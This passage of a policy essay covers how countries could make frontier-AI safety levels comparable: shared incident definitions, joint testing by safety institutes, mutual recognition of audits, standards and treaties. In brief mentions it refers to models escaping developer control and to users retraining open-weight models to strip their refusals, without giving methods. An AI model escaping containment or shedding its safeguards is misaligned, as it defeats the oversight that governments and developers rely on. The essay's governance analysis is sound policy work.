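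A common scale would also give small countries more influence than they could have with rules of their own. Suppose meeting a country's safety rules costs a developer $30 million a year. The developer would comply in a country where it earns a profit of $200 million, but might leave one where it earns $10 million. If the smaller country accepted the safeguards and test results that the developer had already produced for the larger one, the extra cost would be close to zero.

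### Too few testers

A small country may be able to require a test that it can't carry out itself. *AI도 '스트레스 테스트' 한다* (정, 2026) reports that South Korea's AI Safety Institute tests domestic and foreign models for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity, national security and autonomous action. The institute has only six technical evaluators, so it can't repeat every important test that developers run.

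Countries would need far fewer people if they shared the work. On the rough figures used earlier for audits, examining 30 models a year in moderate depth takes about 69 people. Ten countries that each examined all 30 would need about 690 people in total. If they divided the models among themselves, each would need about seven, one more than South Korea has now.

Some tests would still have to be local. A filter that blocks a request for weapons advice in English may miss the same request in Korean, and a model may be more dangerous in a country whose hospitals run old software. South Korea could accept another institute's results on a model's biological knowledge and focus its own testing on Korean-language attacks and Korean systems.

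Australia plans to split the technical work and the legal powers between two bodies. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the new regulator would work with the country's AI Safety Institute, which would provide technical oversight. This arrangement makes sense for a country with few experts, because the institute can cooperate with foreign testers while the regulator keeps the final decision.

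### Standards that other countries can't read

The White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026. It had not released the framework as of September 10, CBS News reported. Until it does, other governments cannot align their safety levels with the framework's definitions, and a developer that passes the American tests cannot show a foreign regulator what the result means.

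Testers have good reasons to keep some material secret, since developers could train a model on published test questions and questions about weapons might help an attacker. But a government can still publish the dangers it tests for, the boundary between levels and the qualifications of its testers. Allies with suitable security clearance could examine the rest.

The British cyber bill may create another obstacle. Telecompaper reports that the government would restrict international information sharing to partners in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the UK, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Japan, South Korea and Singapore all have AI safety institutes but belong to none of these groups, so Britain could not send them information about an AI incident under such a limit. A safety level standard that covered all these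 countries would need a separate agreement on what information they may exchange.

### Models with published weights

Containment works only while the developer controls the weights. Chinese developers increasingly publish theirs, and the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects the low cost of such models to speed their adoption worldwide. Once weights are public, no government can recall them. If 10,000 people download a model and 99 per cent obey an order to delete it, 100 copies remain, and each owner can make more.

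Users can retrain an open model to remove its refusals, so a tester who examines the published version with its safeguards in place will assign it too low a level. The level should depend on what the model can do after a skilled team has tried to remove those safeguards.

A scale can still govern the decision to publish a model's weights. At the upper levels, the law could forbid release until tests show that the model stays below the dangerous thresholds even with its safeguards removed. Only a country with power over the developer can enforce that rule before release. For many open models that country is China, and its rules for public AI services do not serve this purpose.

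Governments elsewhere can regulate the cloud companies that host an open model and the businesses that build products with it. They can do little about someone who runs it privately, but they can make attacks harder. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that governments and companies should use the time between a breakthrough at the frontier and its wider spread to strengthen likely targets. Its examples include fixing software flaws faster and screening customers and genetic sequences better. These defences work against a dangerous model from any country, with or without an international agreement.

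A ban on open release would also disadvantage small countries. Their institutes can study an open model for as long as they like without the developer's permission, which they can't do with a closed one. That is a good reason to limit any ban to the highest levels.

### Ways to make national systems comparable

Governments and companies have suggested several remedies. Most build on something that already exists, but none yet gives a frontier model the same safety level in several countries.

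| Remedy | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | One definition of a critical safety incident in three US states | International levels and incident categories |
| Joint testing | A network of national institutes that has run trial exercises | Joint tests that decide a model's level |
| Recognition of audits | Agreements in aviation and chemicals | Recognition of frontier AI assessments |
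| Technical standards | Standards for how organisations manage AI | A standard for grading a model's hazard |
| Treaty | A European-led convention on AI and human rights | A global convention on AI safety |

Shared definitions are the easiest place to start. Microsoft wants countries to adopt compatible categories of incident, use common fields in their reports and name national points of contact. With a list of contacts, OpenAI's warning might not have gone to a general inbox in Australia. Common categories would also let countries compare their statistics. California's incident count now leaves out most events without an injury, so a difference between its count and the EU's would reflect their definitions more than their safety.

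Countries can share one scale without having identical laws. Each could keep its own categories and publish a table that converts them to the common scale. South Korea, for example, could list which common levels trigger its safety duty. Gaps in the table would show legislators which dangerous models their law doesn't cover.

Joint testing has already begun on a small scale. Ten members, including the EU, launched an international network of AI safety institutes in November 2024. Australia was a founding member, according to AI, Data & Analytics Network's *Australia forms new institute to strengthen AI safety*, but China was not. In 2025 the network published results from a joint test of models in ten languages. Institutes use these exercises to improve their methods, not to approve or block releases.

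The institutes could next rate the same model independently and compare the results before discussing them. If Britain put it at the third level and Japan at the second, they could trace the difference to the tasks, the tools or how hard they had tried to draw out its abilities. Until such differences are small, no country should accept another's rating automatically.

Under mutual recognition, one country would rely on another's assessment instead of repeating it. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, offers a useful precedent in chemicals. Since 1981, its members have accepted each other's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed test methods and quality rules, but each country decides for itself whether to restrict a chemical. An AI agreement could likewise require countries to accept each other's properly conducted tests while letting each government choose the safety level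 and safeguards.

Microsoft would limit recognition to credible assessments with equivalent requirements and methods. This would exclude audits like those planned in Illinois, which measure each developer against the developer's own framework. Recognition would spare Microsoft repeated tests, so the company has an interest in it, but it would also save small regulators work.

Aviation shows why a country should keep the right to refuse recognition. Regulators in Europe and the United States normally rely heavily on each other's aircraft certificates. After two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, European regulators grounded the aircraft a day before American regulators did. They then did their own review and cleared it in January 2021, two months after the Americans. An AI agreement could let any member suspend recognition after a serious escape, provided it gave its reasons and set a date for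 review.

International technical standards suit the parts of the system that change slowly. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, lets an auditor certify how an organisation manages its AI, but it does not grade how hazardous a model is. An international standard usually takes about three years to write, which is longer than Anthropic kept its numbered levels for future models. Standards bodies could specify what a test report contains, how testers record their methods and which logs a developer keeps. National agencies could then update the capability thresholds more often.

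Only a treaty could commit both the United States and China. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in 2024. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law but has no hazard levels. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. The United States and China are both members, so the G20 is a reasonable place to try. Reynolds's objection that one country cannot regulate the frontier alone is also an argument for such a convention.

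A treaty also needs a way to detect cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect in 1975 without an inspection system, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme after joining it. Checking compliance with a limit on AI development would be difficult too, because a data centre looks much the same whether it trains a dangerous model or runs a harmless one. Narayan told Parliament that Britain would explore how its expertise in computer hardware could help verify claims about AI development. That work is at an early stage.

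A narrower treaty could come sooner. Five months after the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, governments adopted a convention that requires a country to notify others promptly of a nuclear accident that could affect them. The Soviet Union and the United States both joined, although they were rivals and had no common rules for reactor design. An equivalent for AI could require a government to warn any country whose systems an escaped model had reached. But governments can pass on only what they know, and US federal law does not yet require developers to report escapes.
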